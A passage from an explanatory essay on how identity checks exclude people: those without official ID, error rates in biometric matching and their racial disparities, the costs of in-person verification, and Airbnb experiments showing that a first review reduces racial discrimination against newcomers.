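Impersonal checks exclude a different group, people without official or digital ID. The World Bank now estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity. The total has fallen from over a billion in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, and many of those still without proof are children whose births were never registered. Close to 3 billion people have no access to a digital ID. The gaps are widest among women, people in rural areas and people with little education, according to UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*.

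These worldwide figures are a poor guide to a bank in London or a college in California, where most applicants have documents. They matter more for institutions that deal with strangers around the world, such as online marketplaces and preprint servers. If people needed a digital ID to get a personhood credential, roughly a third of humanity could not get one, though supporters of these credentials want several ways to enrol.

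An identity check doesn't depend on whom the applicant knows, but the remedy for people who fail it often does. The invented organisation's identity check turned away 450 real people, and 300 of them were assumed to have someone who could vouch for them. That number is too high if people without documents also tend to lack friends in approved professions. If only one in five could find someone, as among applicants in general, 90 would get in and 360 would still be shut out. The overlap between people who fail the check and people who have no one to vouch for them matters more than the size of either group. The figures above suggest that the overlap may be large, since poverty and a lack of education are linked to both problems.

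### Faces and fingerprints that don't match

Biometric software may fail to match a person with their own record, perhaps because manual work has worn down their fingerprints or their passport photo is old. It may also match two different people. A false match lets an impostor through when the software compares an applicant's face with one document, but turns an honest newcomer away as a duplicate when it searches a register to see whether someone has enrolled before.

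This kind of error becomes more common as a register grows. Suppose a system wrongly matches two people once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, about as many as World had verified by April 2026, it would turn away nearly 2% of honest newcomers. With a billion enrolled, which is World's goal, it would turn away 63%. A system that large needs an error rate thousands of times lower, which is one reason to scan irises instead of faces.

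In tests published in 2019, NIST found that many face-matching programs wrongly matched photographs of African American and Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as photographs of white people, although some programs showed hardly any difference. Programs with a large difference make people in those groups easier to impersonate and more likely to be wrongly refused as duplicates of someone already enrolled. An institution buying identity checks can ask the supplier for error rates by group.

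Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2020) used a large experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand to study the effects of introducing fingerprint checks, linked to the Aadhaar identity number, in shops that distribute subsidised food. On average the checks did not reduce the amount of food that went missing. But the 23% of recipients who had not already registered an Aadhaar number for the scheme received about a tenth less than before. Much of the problem was therefore in enrolment, and an institution that tested only the accuracy of its scanners would miss it.

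### The cost of turning up

Anyone can in principle attend in person, even without a well-placed friend or a recent phone. But the journey costs some applicants much more than others. Suppose the nearest office is three hours away by bus, the return ticket costs $30 and the applicant loses a day's wages of $100. Spending $130 is worthwhile for a chance at a salaried job but not for a $100 website repair, and someone claiming a small benefit may not have the money.

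Employers can pay for finalists to travel, but may then invite fewer candidates from far away. Applicants abroad may need a visa to attend. Some disabled people can't travel or can't use the building when they get there. The independent researcher who objected to arXiv's endorsement rule complained of a similar burden. An institution can send staff to people's homes or use local post offices and libraries, though each visit costs it more than a video call.

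A meeting also shows the interviewer the applicant's race, age and any visible disability. Pedulla and Pager cite field experiments in which Black job seekers needed about twice as many applications as white job seekers to get the same number of interviews. Meeting more applicants in person may catch more impostors without reducing unequal treatment of honest applicants.

### Guests without a review

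Reputation systems exclude newcomers, who have no ratings, and employers or hosts may rely instead on assumptions about the newcomer's race. *Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2019) describes earlier research in which Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with African American-sounding names than otherwise identical guests with white-sounding names.

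*Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* reports four randomised experiments in which Cui, Li and Zhang sent requests from fictitious guests to 1,801 hosts. When guests had no reviews, requests from those with African American-sounding names were 19.2 percentage points less likely to succeed. A single positive review reduced the gap so much that the researchers could no longer detect it. A guest's own claims to be tidy and friendly made no difference.

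These results help explain why people discriminate, which hiring records rarely show. Fernandez and Greenberg (2013) point out in *Race, Network Hiring, and Statistical Discrimination* that employers may reject minority applicants out of dislike or because they guess at ability from race, and that both motives lead to fewer minority hires. A host who simply disliked Black guests would have no reason to change their mind after reading a review. Most of the Airbnb hosts who discriminated seem to have been guessing, and a stranger's review of a real stay gave them better information. A vouch could help a minority applicant in the same way, if the applicant can get one.

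The experiments also show how easily the remedy can be abused. The guests were all synthetic identities, and hosts accepted them more readily because of a review the researchers had arranged. The summary published by the Cato Institute therefore recommends that platforms link every review to a transaction. It also suggests reminding or paying users to write reviews, especially for new users.

The people who most need a first review still have a harder time getting one. Suppose hosts accept half of the requests from white newcomers and 31% of those from Black newcomers, a gap like the one in the experiments. A white newcomer then needs two requests on average to get a first stay, and a Black newcomer needs more than three. Some will give up before then, and a site that counts only completed stays will not record their attempts.
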